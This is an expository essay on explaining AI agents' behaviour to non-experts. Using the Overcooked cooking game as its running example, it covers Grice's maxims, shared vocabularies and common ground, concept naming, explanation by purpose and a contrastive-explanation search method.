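# Explaining an Agent's Behaviour to Non-Experts: What Explainer and Explainee Must Share

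## Agents, states and explanations: the background

Explainable artificial intelligence studies how to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Part of the field deals with agents, which are systems that repeatedly observe their situation and choose an action, such as household robots or computer-controlled players in video games. A person who interacts with an agent may want to know what it is about to do, why it did what it did, or why it did not do something that looked more sensible. The explainer, which may be a person or a system, has to answer in words or symbols that the person can read. Engineers who build agents can sometimes use the agent's internal numbers as an explanation, but most other people cannot. For them, the usefulness of an explanation depends on what they share with the explainer: a vocabulary, agreement on what the words refer to, and enough background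 knowledge to make use of them.

### An agent in a kitchen

A simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked is a useful example because the task is familiar but the agents' behaviour is hard to interpret. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to study how well AI agents cooperate with people, and researchers later used it to study explanation. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. At every step a cook can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. For example, a cook who interacts with a pot while holding an onion puts the onion in. The cooks cannot stand on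 the same tile, so they get in each other's way in a narrow kitchen.

The state is the full situation at one moment, as the system records it: where both cooks stand, which way they face, what they carry, what is in the pot and how long it has been cooking. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), a review of more than 250 papers, gives the usual notation. A policy π assigns either one action to each state, π(s) = a, or a probability to each action in a given state, π(a|s). Reinforcement learning produces this rule through training, without anyone writing it by hand. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward (here, the points for soup), and a training procedure adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

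The policies that Carroll and colleagues trained this way are neural networks, not lists of instructions that one could print and hand over, such as "when you hold an onion and the pot has room, walk to the pot". The network receives the state as 20 grids of numbers, each the size of the kitchen. One grid marks the agent's own position, another the way it faces, and others the dispensers and the objects on the counters. Three layers scan the grids for local patterns, then three more layers of 32 units each process the results, and the network outputs a choice among the six actions. It is tiny by current standards, but the layer sizes imply that the scanning layers alone contain 23,750 adjustable weights. Anyone can inspect all of them, but nothing in training required any weight to correspond to "the pot is full" or to anything else a cook would mention.

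Carroll and colleagues noticed a habit that illustrates the difficulty. In one cramped kitchen, agents that had trained only with other AI agents always delivered their soup by moving right, then down, then interacting, even when a human player was blocking the way in the top right corner and they could have gone down first and then right. The human players worked this out and learned to keep clear, so they could predict what the agent would do without being given an explanation or learning why it did it. Something in the agents' weights produces the habit, but reading the weights would not have helped the players.

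### An explanation answers a question

The explainer gives an explanation and the explainee receives it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about everyday explanation, treats explaining as a social process that transfers knowledge from explainer to explainee. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares several definitions and settles on one centred on the recipient, in which an explanation is a piece of information that contributes to a person's understanding of some matter, in a given context and for a given goal. Its example is a smart coffee machine, whose possible explainees include coffee drinkers, maintenance workers and software developers. A fault code might explain a problem to a maintenance worker but not to a coffee drinker. The explainer need not be the machine being explained.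 A phone app can explain the coffee machine, and a separate program can watch an Overcooked agent and describe its behaviour, as the programs that build policy graphs do.

An explanation is also an answer, and people put quite different questions to an agent.

"What will you do?" is a request for a forecast. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes an Overcooked display in which arrows on the kitchen floor show the AI partner's predicted moves, for instance right, right, up, so that the human can step aside in time. The arrows don't explain the moves, though a player who knows the game may guess that the partner is taking an onion to the pot.

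Miller argues that why-questions nearly always contrast what happened with an alternative that the person expected, which he calls the foil. The person may state the foil ("why not that?") or leave it unspoken ("why this?"). The foil determines what counts as an answer. Suppose the agent has just carried an onion to the left-hand pot. "The pot was not full yet" is a good reply to someone who expected it to fetch a dish, but the same reply, though true, doesn't help someone who expected it to use the right-hand pot, because it doesn't explain the choice of pot.

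Researchers have mostly studied why-questions, but it is not clear that these are the questions users care about most. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask. Only 9.8% were why-questions. Of these, 28% named a foil, such as why the robot had thrown the milk away instead of asking first. Another 4.3% concerned future actions and needs. The largest group, 21.4%, asked for plain details of what the robot had done, and when participants rated how important their questions were, why-questions came second from the bottom. The study probably understates the demand for reasons, because the clips lasted about half a minute and the robots' actions did not affect the participants. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume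 that every puzzled person wants a cause.

### What a good answer requires

The most common standard for a good answer in this literature comes from the philosophy of language. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, started from the observation that conversation is normally a joint effort with some accepted purpose, and set out four groups of maxims that cooperative speakers follow. He illustrated each with a case of practical help, and each carries over to an agent that has to account for itself:

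- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. An agent that lists the contents of the whole kitchen in reply to a question about one onion has broken this maxim.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you have no adequate evidence for. A baker who needs sugar does not expect salt. An account of an agent has to match how the agent really behaves and what its behaviour depends on.
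- Relation: be relevant. A person mixing a cake does not want a good book at that moment, or even an oven cloth, which may be welcome later. A reply has to address the question and, where there is one, the foil.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscure and ambiguous expressions, be brief, be orderly. An explanation has to use terms that its recipient can follow.

Hilton, a psychologist whose work Miller reviews, argued that explanations are a kind of conversation and so are subject to the same maxims. Miller describes a study that supports this. Tetlock and Boettger told some participants that a man named David studied 3 hours a week and others that he studied 31, then asked them to predict his grades. When the experimenters added irrelevant facts about David, both groups gave less extreme predictions. In a follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the facts had been selected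 at random, and the effect disappeared. People apparently assume that a speaker includes each fact for a reason, so irrelevant detail in an explanation can change the listener's conclusions as well as waste their time. One remedy, which *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends, is to use the foil to decide what to include. An answer that covers only the difference between what happened and what the person expected will tend to be short and relevant.

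Two of the maxims, Quality and Manner, are especially hard to satisfy together. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) connect Quality with reliability, meaning that the explanation is correct about the agent's behaviour, and Manner with interpretability, meaning that the recipient can understand and use the explanation. They point out that reliability depends only on the sender and interpretability on the receiver. An explanation can therefore have either one without the other.

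The soup route shows both. Suppose a player asks why the agent went right rather than down. One reply gives the agent's own estimates of how much reward will follow each action, which specialists call Q-values. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared its own method with messages of this kind in an experiment where an agent crosses a map, with averages of 9.84 if the agent goes up and 9.66 if it goes down. Such a reply can be accurate, but a player who has never heard of Q-values cannot tell what 9.84 measures, and even a specialist learns only that one number is larger, not why. Another reply is "because that is the quickest way to the counter". Everyone understands this, and it is true in an empty kitchen, where going right takes three actions and going down takes four. But a player who believed it would wrongly expect the agent to go round when somebody blocks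 the quick way, which is when the player needs to predict what the agent will do.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue that, at the extreme, the most reliable explanation of a complex model would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the most interpretable might be a simplified account that misleads. The right balance depends on who is asking. Gimenez-Abalos (2024) notes in *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* that a student learning how such systems work may prefer the code.

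People only sometimes notice when a message is beyond them. In an experiment reported in *Why? Why not? When?* (2021), several participants gave up on written explanations of an agent, complaining that these were too wordy and too difficult. But in a study described in *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), people with and without a background in AI saw an agent's Q-values without labels identifying the numbers or the action each belonged to. Although this presentation completely failed the maxim of Manner, it raised both groups' trust in the agent and their opinion of its intelligence, which the researchers had not anticipated.

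### Who counts as a non-expert

A "non-expert" may lack knowledge of AI, knowledge of the task, or the ability to program. Someone who has played Overcooked for years but does not know how AI systems work may not find a Q-value useful. A machine-learning engineer who has never seen the game will understand what a policy is, but not why the agent is waiting beside a pot with two onions in it. Someone who cannot program has trouble with an explanation written as nested if-then conditions, even when they know every word in it. One person can have any combination of these gaps, and filling one may not help with the others.

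In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue against placing people on a single scale from novice to expert. They distinguish knowledge of machine learning, of the subject the data describe, and of the setting in which people use the system. Within each, they separate what a person learned from textbooks, what they can do with the tools, and what they know from experience. A study may class both a doctor and a patient as "end users" of a diagnostic program, even though they have little else in common.

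The distinction affects study results. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compared explanations of an agent given as text, a decision tree (a branching chart of conditions) and a program. Participants with little computer science experience predicted the agent's actions better from a modified version of the text than from the tree or the program. With more experience, the advantage shifted towards trees and programs. A study that recruited only computer science students could easily have recommended the wrong format for everyone else. Non-experts can also lack knowledge of the task. In one scenario of *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), an agent explained how to get the most out of Social Security to people who did not know the subject, so the explanation had to teach the task itself.

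### How researchers measure understanding

Three measures recur in studies with human participants. In next-action prediction, participants see a state, usually with an explanation, and say what the agent will do. In task performance, they do a task themselves, alone or in a team with the agent, and the researchers record how well it goes. In self-rating, they report how well they think they understand, typically by rating on a five-point scale how much they agree with a statement such as "I understand how the autonomous system made this decision", from the questionnaire in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026).

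Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, discuss the strengths and weaknesses of the first two, prediction and task performance. Prediction is easy to score, but participants may guess right. In *Experiential Explanations* they had to say whether the agent would go up or down, so random guesses would be right about half the time. A prediction test also rules out any explanation that mentions the next action, such as the arrows on the kitchen floor, because it would give the answer away. It is also a poor measure of whether people understand a plan that runs over hundreds of steps. Task performance is closer to what explanations are for, but people can do well without one, like the players who learned to stay out of the top right corner.

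Self-rating is the easiest of the three measures to use and, according to Gyevnar and Towers, the one researchers commonly favour when they test on people at all. It records participants' opinions of an explanation, which matter because people may not use an explanation they find baffling. However, *Beyond Satisfaction* found only a weak correlation between participants' satisfaction and their test results. A claim that an explanation "improved understanding" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used and which of the three gaps the participants had.

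## What must be shared: words, what they refer to, and background knowledge

An explainer and an explainee have a shared code when they use the same words or symbols and agree on what each one refers to. For a word w that describes states, let E(w) be the set of states in which the explainer would apply w, and H(w) the set in which the explainee would. They share w if both sets exist and contain the same states, at least among the states that could come up in the exchange. A player and a program may apply "full" to a pot in the same states but to a counter in different ones.

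A shared code lets the explainee work out what the explainer is claiming. The explainee also needs to know enough about the task for the claim to explain anything. An explanation can therefore fail in three ways, all of which can happen in Overcooked: a word is missing, the two sides apply a word to different states, or the explainee lacks background knowledge.

Suppose a program explains an agent's behaviour using a list of predicates (statements that are true or false of a state) about what each cook holds and what the pots contain. The agent approaches a narrow passage with an onion, then steps back because its partner is coming through. No predicate mentions the partner's position, so the program cannot express the reason. It may even use the predicates it has to give a wrong reason, such as "because the agent holds an onion". The explainee can also lack a necessary word, like the player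 who has never heard of Q-values.

A mismatch in reference is harder to notice, because both sides know the words and neither has a reason to ask about them. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues named several goals that an Overcooked agent might have. "Start cooking" means putting an onion into an empty pot, and "cook" means adding one to a pot that already has an onion in it. In the game, however, soup only begins to cook once the pot holds three onions. A player who reads that the agent intends to start cooking could reasonably expect soup in about 20 steps, when the pot will still need two more onions after this one.

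A clear and true explanation can still fail if the listener lacks background knowledge. In the kitchen layout where a counter separates the two cooks, the cook beside the pots gets onions and dishes only when the partner passes them across. Suppose that cook's behaviour is explained as "The agent is standing still because both pots are full of soup." A newcomer would think that full pots are a reason to get moving. The sentence explains the waiting only to someone who knows that the cook needs a dish to take soup out of a pot, and that the dishes are on the other side of the counter.

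Each failure needs a different repair. The program needs a predicate for the partner's position, "start cooking" needs a better name, and the newcomer needs to learn about the dishes. Similarly, in medicine, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, note that a physician explains a diagnosis one way to a patient and another way to colleagues. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of "intraepithelial", a word that a doctor may need but a patient may find meaningless. The patient could learn from a dictionary that it means "within the layer of cells that lines an organ", but not why the doctor cares whether something has stayed within that layer.

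### How people come to share a code

People rarely check that they share a code before they start talking. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how they rely instead on common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that each person has and takes the other to have too. When Alan says "my dogs" to Barbara and means his feet, they must both come to believe that he means his feet. Common ground is broader than a shared code because it also includes facts about the world. Clark and Brennan call adding to common ground "grounding", but in AI the word usually means the link between a symbol and the states in which it applies.

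On their account, a speaker presents an utterance, which becomes a contribution to the conversation only when the listener accepts it by giving evidence of understanding. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks whether Barbara and her husband have a car. She repeats "have a car?" and he confirms before she answers no. Alan had uttered the question, but he hadn't succeeded in asking it until Barbara had worked out how it ended. Understanding must reach "a criterion sufficient for current purposes", though it need not be perfect, and both people must believe that it has reached that criterion.

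People also look for positive signs that the listener has understood them, such as a nod, continued attention or a sensible reply. In one example, Groucho Marx tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where. Both know the word "meet", but only Chico's reply reveals that they understand it differently.

A program that only displays text gets no such reply, so it cannot tell a player who misreads "start cooking" from one who reads it correctly, since both look equally attentive. It also cannot ask for help with its wording, as one speaker did in an experiment on describing abstract figures. Unsure whether "the person ice skating that has two arms" would identify the right figure, the speaker said it as a question, which invited the partner to suggest something better. Tests in which participants predict the agent's next action partly make up for this, because the experimenter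 can tell from a wrong prediction that the participant did not understand something.

In his book *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis asked the more basic question of what makes a group's words mean what they do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts, philosophers had long suspected that language rests on convention but struggled to say how, since people could hardly have agreed on their first words without already having a language. Lewis's account doesn't require an explicit agreement. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) presents the core of it as a game in which two players each choose A or B and do well only if they choose the same one. For example, two cooks might need to settle whether "ready" means that the pot has three onions in it or that the soup has finished cooking. The choice is arbitrary, since either meaning works if both cooks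 adopt it, and once they have, neither gains by switching alone. Lewis's full definition adds that nearly everyone conforms and that the convention is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

If Lewis is right, an engineer cannot make a label shared just by choosing it carefully, because the other side must also use it in the same way. The public already has conventions for "start" and "cook", so an engineer who redefines them is the only one using the new meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Noam Chomsky and Donald Davidson among those who doubt that convention explains language. The point about labels holds even if they are right, since it requires only that the two sides use a label in the same way on that occasion, for whatever reason.

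### When a learned concept may carry a human name

Engineers know how they defined their own labels, but a trained system also contains internal quantities that nobody defined. Someone may want to give one of these a name, such as "onions in the pot". Marconato and colleagues set out mathematical conditions under which a person's name for a concept may also be used for a machine's concept.

They imagine a person with a row of knobs, one for each of the person's own concepts, and a display of the machine's internal quantities. Turning a knob changes one feature of the world. If the person can see which quantity responds, and how, they can give that quantity the knob's name. In the simplest case, where turning one knob leaves the others alone, each named quantity must have the form

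M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

Here M_j is the machine's quantity, G_π(j) is the one human concept matched to it, N_j is random noise, and μ_j is the function that turns the concept's value into the machine's. The formula must satisfy two conditions. While the matched concept stays fixed, M_j must not respond to changes in anything else. As the concept increases, M_j must on average either always rise or always fall.

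Suppose a quantity is 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 for pots with zero, one, two and three onions, whatever else is happening in the kitchen. It can be called "onions in the pot". If it also rises when the partner comes closer, it mixes two concepts and should not have that name. If the values for the same pots were instead 0.6, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4, the quantity would still depend only on the onions, but a player could not predict how one more onion would change it. Researchers often aim for representations in which each quantity encodes only one feature of the world, a property they call disentanglement. Marconato and colleagues consider this property too weak because a quantity with scrambled values like these still has it.

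Training a system on examples that people have labelled doesn't guarantee a match either. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers trained a model to report the shape and size of white figures that always appeared in the centre of a black image, then moved the figures towards the corners. A second program, which received only the "shape" and "size" readings, identified which corner a figure was near more often than chance. The readings therefore also contained information about position. The usual test, which checks how often the readings agree with the labels, does not reveal this.

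Names also create causal expectations. Someone who knows that hot metal changes colour would not accept "temperature" as the name of a quantity if changing it had no matching effect on the machine's representation of colour. A player who sees a quantity called "onions in the pot" will expect soup to start cooking when that number reaches three. So a name may bring to mind background knowledge that doesn't apply to the machine's concept.

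Marconato and colleagues do not claim that their conditions determine whether an explanation will succeed. A person can misread a message through inattention or overload even when its concepts match perfectly. A perfect match is also not strictly necessary, since small differences in meaning rarely matter and only the concepts that appear in the messages have to match. If a program only explains why apples are ripe, it and its user need not agree on what "blue" means. This is close to Clark and Brennan's "current purposes". The conditions are a reasoned guess at what a person could follow, and testing them would require experiments with people.

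### "Sugar_high": an everyday name on a machine's threshold

In an example from Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, a program finds predicates with a decision tree instead of asking a person for them. The tree looks for the cut-off points at which the agent's actions change. It might produce two predicates, "sugar_high" and "sugar_low", separated by whatever number it arrived at. The researchers point out that such predicates may themselves need explaining.

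The explainee knows the words but may apply them differently. Suppose the tree's cut-off for "high" is 40 grams, while the explainee's is 60. Their labels would then differ for every state between 40 and 60 grams. The harm depends on how often the agent is in those states, which may be often, because the tree puts its cut-off where the agent's behaviour changes.

A quantity can match one human concept but not another that sounds nearly the same. The predicate depends only on the amount of sugar and never switches from high to low as the amount rises. Its value is constant on either side of the cut-off, so it doesn't strictly meet the condition that it keep rising, but it plainly has something to do with sugar. "Sugar" is therefore a fair name to pass on. "High" isn't, because the explainee's cut-off is at a different amount.

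Replacing "sugar_high" with "more than 40 grams of sugar" lets the two sides agree on both the words and the states they refer to. But 40 grams may be nothing more than a convenient place for the tree to split the data. An explainee who knows of no reason why 40 should matter learns when the agent changes its behaviour but not why. The numerical label is still better, because the explainee can see that a reason is missing. "Sugar_high" suggests a reason, that there was too much sugar, which nobody has established.

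### Is a shared code necessary?

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues write that if the explainee does not share the code, the result "will hardly be interpretable". Sreedharan and colleagues likewise hold that explanation requires a shared vocabulary. The reasoning behind such claims can be set out in steps:

1. An explanation succeeds only if the explainee comes to understand something about the agent from it.
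2. The explainee receives the words, not the meaning that the explainer had in mind.
3. To turn the words into a claim about the agent, the explainee has to connect each word with some set of states, and has only their own connections to go on.
4. If the explainee has no connection for a word, the sentence makes no definite claim for them. If they have a different one, it makes a different claim from the explainer's.
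5. So without a shared code, the explainee learns either nothing from the explanation or something that the explainer did not mean, which will be true only by luck.

Step 1 is about understanding. Someone could reject it and define an explanation as a true account of causes, whether or not anybody follows it. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it concerns truth instead.

Step 4 is more doubtful because it treats the connections as fixed and all-or-nothing. People often work out unfamiliar words from context. A player who sees the label "preparing" beside a pot with one onion, and again beside a pot with two, will probably guess what it means. Slight mismatches often do no harm, as Marconato and colleagues say. The step is defensible if it requires only that explainer and explainee share the code closely enough for the purpose by the time the explainee has to use the explanation.

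Even then, the argument applies only to understanding that comes from words. The players in the cramped kitchen learned to predict the agent's soup route without receiving any messages.

### Showing instead of describing

If people can learn by watching, an explainer might not need words, let alone a shared vocabulary. It could play recordings of the agent in similar situations, or highlight the part of the screen that most affected the agent's choice.

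Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that communicating only through images, video and highlighted regions puts an "intolerably high cognitive load" on people. They suggest that this may be why humans developed symbolic language. They propose that AI systems offer symbols as well as pictures, using words that already mean something to the user, whatever the system uses for its own reasoning. They concede that showing can work for skills that people find hard to put into words, but note that even basketball players have names for their moves.

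The rule "keep the counter clear when your partner needs it to pass dishes" can be explained in one sentence to someone who shares the explainer's language. Teaching it through recordings would require clips with and without onions on the counter, and with and without a partner waiting. The viewer would then have to notice which of the many differences between the clips mattered.

However, the paper is a position paper, and it argues this point without comparing how much effort people spend on clips and on sentences. The nearest thing to evidence is EXPAND, a system Kambhampati's group built to take advice from people. The person names the objects that matter, and an object detector finds them in the image, so the person doesn't have to mark the regions by hand. This saves effort when a person is instructing a machine, but it doesn't show that people find highlighted regions hard to read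 when the machine is explaining.

Ambiguity is a better reason to doubt that showing is enough. Marconato and colleagues describe an image classifier that puts a picture of a red sports car in the "positive" class. Highlighting the pixels that led to this result picks out the car but doesn't show whether the classifier responded to its being a car, being red or being sporty, so the viewer can't tell how it will classify a red bus. In Overcooked, a highlighted pot could mean that the agent chose it because it was full, empty or close. The viewer also has to know what highlighting is for. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, report that readers can take marked text to be a definition, something easy to forget or something the marker disagreed with, among other possibilities. So explaining by highlighting also requires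 a shared code.

How much an explanation needs words depends on the question. Arrows on the kitchen floor show where the agent is about to go better than the words "right, right, up" do. Many of the questions people wanted to ask household robots were about simple details of what the robot had done, and a recording could answer a good number of them. Words are much harder to replace when the question is why the agent acted, whether it always acts that way, or why it did not do what the person expected. A simulator could show the expected alternative and how it would have turned out, but the viewer would still have to work out which difference between the two recordings was the reason for the agent's choice.

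### Purposes as a vocabulary people already have

Explainers can take some of their vocabulary from everyday speech, since people already talk about behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and purposes. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that these concepts amount to a "language" for understanding behaviour. Drawing on work by the psychologist Bertram Malle, they distinguish an actor's internal picture of the world, what shaped that picture, and what affected the outcome independently of it.

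Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera made the car misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. The misread sign was part of the car's internal picture, and the debris shaped that picture. The speeding car then went over a bump that it could not detect and left the road. The bump affected the outcome but not how the car represented the sign. Jacovi and colleagues warn that if an explanation leaves out one of these parts, the listener may fill it in with a wrong guess. For example, someone who hears only about the bump may assume that the car read the sign correctly.

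People have a strong habit of explaining behaviour by its purpose. Montese (2026), summarising the work of Malle and of the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, writes that when people regard behaviour as intentional, they most often cite the actor's intention as its cause. The habit extends to things that have no intentions. In a 1944 experiment cited by Jacovi and colleagues, Heider and Simmel found that people attributed human-like behaviour to simple moving shapes.

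In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people also explain self-driving cars this way. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each with one blue car. In the first of two studies, 54 people watched seven animations each and learned where the blue car was heading. For each animation, they answered four prompts in their own words: what the car did, why it did this rather than something else to reach its goal, how the situation influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Half of the participants read that it was a self-driving car, and the other half read only that it was a car.

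In the second study, 382 other people each rated 13 of the resulting explanations, not including the plain descriptions. They judged how much each one concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, and how satisfying, complete and detailed it was. The researchers averaged the last three ratings into a single quality score. In a separate question, participants said whether the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car.

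Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained phrases that express purpose, such as "waited to" or "in order to", though nobody had asked the writers to include purposes. People tended to give higher quality scores to explanations that seemed more concerned with the car's goals, and this perceived focus on goals predicted both quality and trust better than any other feature the researchers measured. Whether the writer had been explaining a self-driving car or an ordinary one made no detectable difference to the quality scores.

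The results are less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. Answers about goals scored slightly higher than answers about what would have changed the car's behaviour, but answers about how the situation influenced the car did just as well. Most explanations (73%) mixed several kinds of content. A low-effort answer could still score poorly even if it mentioned a purpose. For a scene in which the car turned a corner and stopped for pedestrians, an answer about obeying the law and keeping the pedestrians safe averaged 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" averaged 2.06. The comparison between self-driving and ordinary cars applied only to the writers, because the raters' quality questions always called the car self-driving. It therefore shows that people write equally good explanations for both, but not whether raters would judge an explanation the same way if they thought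 a person was driving.

All participants lived in the United States, and 343 of the 382 raters had a driving licence, so few would have lacked the background knowledge. Gyevnar and colleagues say that preferences might differ in a field such as network routing. They did not test whether explanations by purpose help people predict what a car will do. In earlier research with a simple program that judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, participants were more satisfied with "if the person had drunk less" explanations than with plain causes. The preference for purposes may therefore depend on whether the system looks like an agent.

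This is good evidence that people don't need to learn the vocabulary of purpose before an explainer can use it with them, but the two sides may still mean different things by the same words. Montese gives an example from work on policy graphs, which are models of an agent's behaviour built from observations. In these graphs, an "intention" is the estimated chance that the agent will fulfil a given goal. The number can be high because the agent's choices favour the goal, or because its surroundings make the goal easy to reach. In everyday speech, an intention is about what someone is trying to achieve. An explainee who reads that a car stopped because it had "a high intention to avoid collisions" will probably take this as the car's motive, though the number may be high partly because the road is empty.

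A greater danger is that the agent doesn't have the kind of purpose people attribute to it. Explanations by purpose are useful largely because a purpose stays the same when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed. But the Overcooked agents with the fixed soup route kept to that route even when a player was in the way, so "it wants to deliver the soup" would mislead a player, just as "because that is the quickest way" would.

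Jacovi and colleagues would count an explanation as successful if nothing the explainee later observes contradicts the understanding it gave them. By that standard, the explanation about wanting to deliver soup would fail the first time the player blocked the route, but it could succeed indefinitely with a player who never did. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat every purpose attributed to an agent as a hypothesis to check against many observations, because a few episodes can seem to confirm almost any explanation. Gyevnar and colleagues worry that, after an accident, a company could describe what its car "wanted" to deflect blame from the people who designed it.

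Jacovi and colleagues list three ways to deal with people's habit of treating machines as if they had minds. Designers can make the system behave as people assume it will, tell people what it can and cannot do, or convince them that it has no mind. For the soup carrier, that would mean training it to go round a player who is in the way, warning players that it won't, or comparing it to a tram, which runs on a fixed route.

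## Explaining an agent's choices in words the user supplies

People already know how to talk about purposes, but "it wants to deliver the soup" doesn't tell a player why a particular move would have failed. That explanation needs words for details of the task, such as "on the ladder" or "soup ready". *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that builds explanations from concepts that users name, so that the words are ones they understand. The agent doesn't need these concepts to make its decisions. It can use pixels or the raw memory of a games console, while a separate procedure connects the users' words to the agent's states.

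### From a question to a search

The agent presents a plan, and the user replies with a foil, which here is a whole alternative plan. The main example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a character has to reach a key. The agent plans to climb down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and continue to the key, at a total cost of 20. A user might ask why it doesn't just walk left, through the skull, or why it doesn't attack the skull, an action the researchers added for the example.

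The system tests the foil in the agent's own model of the task, which can be a simulator or a neural network, as long as the system can try actions in it and see the results. Walking left into the skull fails, so that foil is invalid. Attacking works but costs far more than 20, so that foil is valid but worse. If a foil does at least as well as the plan, the system can't show that the plan was better, and the agent could adopt the foil. For example, the system has no good answer to "Why not go down first?" when going down first was the better route. The Overcooked players who stood in the way of the soup carrier could have put the system in this position.

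The trial run establishes that a foil fails or costs too much, but the words to explain why come from the list of concepts, each of which is a predicate such as "the skull is on the left". For each concept, the researchers train a classifier, a program that takes a state in the machine's format and classifies it by whether the concept applies. They train it on example states where the concept applies and others where it doesn't. In the notation of the previous section, the positive examples are a sample of H(w), the states in which the user would apply the word, and the classifier's set E(w) is an attempt to reproduce H(w).

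### Finding the missing condition

When a foil fails, the system takes the first action that went wrong and looks for a precondition that was missing. A precondition is a fact that must hold for the action to work. The search relies on one piece of logic: if an action works in a state where a concept is absent, that concept cannot be a precondition. It goes as follows:

1. List every concept that was absent from the state in which the action failed. These are the candidates.
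2. Sample other states by walking at random from the states in the plan and the foil.
3. Each time the action works in a sampled state, cross off every candidate that is absent from that state.
4. Stop when no candidates remain or when the sampling budget runs out, and offer a surviving candidate as the explanation.

In an invented example from the Overcooked kitchen, the agent waits beside a pot, and a player asks why it doesn't take the soup. The system tries "take soup" in that state, and the action fails. Of the five concepts the player has supplied, "holding a dish" and "three onions in the pot" were true at the time, so neither can be the missing condition. The other three were false, so they are candidates.

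| State | Did "take soup" work? | Soup ready | Partner beside the agent | Onion on the counter | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | No | No | No | No | All three |
| Sample 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Soup ready, partner beside the agent |
| Sample 2 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No change |
| Sample 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Soup ready |

Sample 1 rules out the onion as a precondition, because the action worked without one on the counter. Sample 2 rules out nothing, because an action can fail when any one of its preconditions is unmet. Sample 3 rules out the partner. The system can now answer, "Taking the soup failed because the soup was not ready."

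Suppose the player never thought of "soup ready". The search starts with only two candidates and rules out the onion at sample 1 and the partner at sample 3, so the system reports that its list of concepts is insufficient. This is useful because a program that had to pick from the list would have blamed the partner or the onion. In the later book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues give two reasons why a word may be missing. The user may know the concept but have overlooked it, in which case the system can ask for it, or the user may not have the concept at all.

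The system won't always detect that a word is missing. If the partner tends to come over when the soup is done, "partner beside the agent" might be true in every successful sample. The system would then fail to rule it out, and the player would hear that the agent couldn't take the soup because the partner was elsewhere.

The two sides also need to agree on what counts as one action. In the real game, taking soup is only one use of "interact". A search that counted every successful "interact" would cross off "soup ready" as soon as the agent picked up an onion. Sreedharan and colleagues assume in the book that action names are settled beforehand. The search can handle more complicated conditions if the system adds compound concepts to the list, such as "not facing the pot, or soup ready", but these make explanations clumsier.

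### When the foil works but costs more

A foil that succeeds has no missing precondition, so the system has to explain its cost. It could list the exact cost of every step, but this wouldn't tell the user what made a step expensive. Sreedharan and colleagues instead use what they call an abstract cost function:

C_abs({c₁, …, c_k}, a) = the lowest cost of action a in any state where c₁, …, c_k are all true

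This gives the user a guarantee of the form "attacking when the skull is on the left costs at least 500". The whole plan costs only 20, so this guarantee is enough to answer the question.

Usually the system has to add up the costs of several steps. One of the paper's test games is a variant of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. Most actions cost 1, but pushing the box from a pink cell costs 10. Suppose the agent's plan costs 15 and the user's foil consists of two moves and two pushes from pink cells. The system might first test the concept "wall on the left". Some of the sampled pushes with a wall on the left cost 10 and others cost 1, so this concept guarantees only that each push costs at least 1. The foil's four steps then cost at least 4 in total, which doesn't show that the foil is worse than the plan. With the concept "on a pink cell", each push costs at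 least 10, so the foil costs at least 22 and is worse than the plan.

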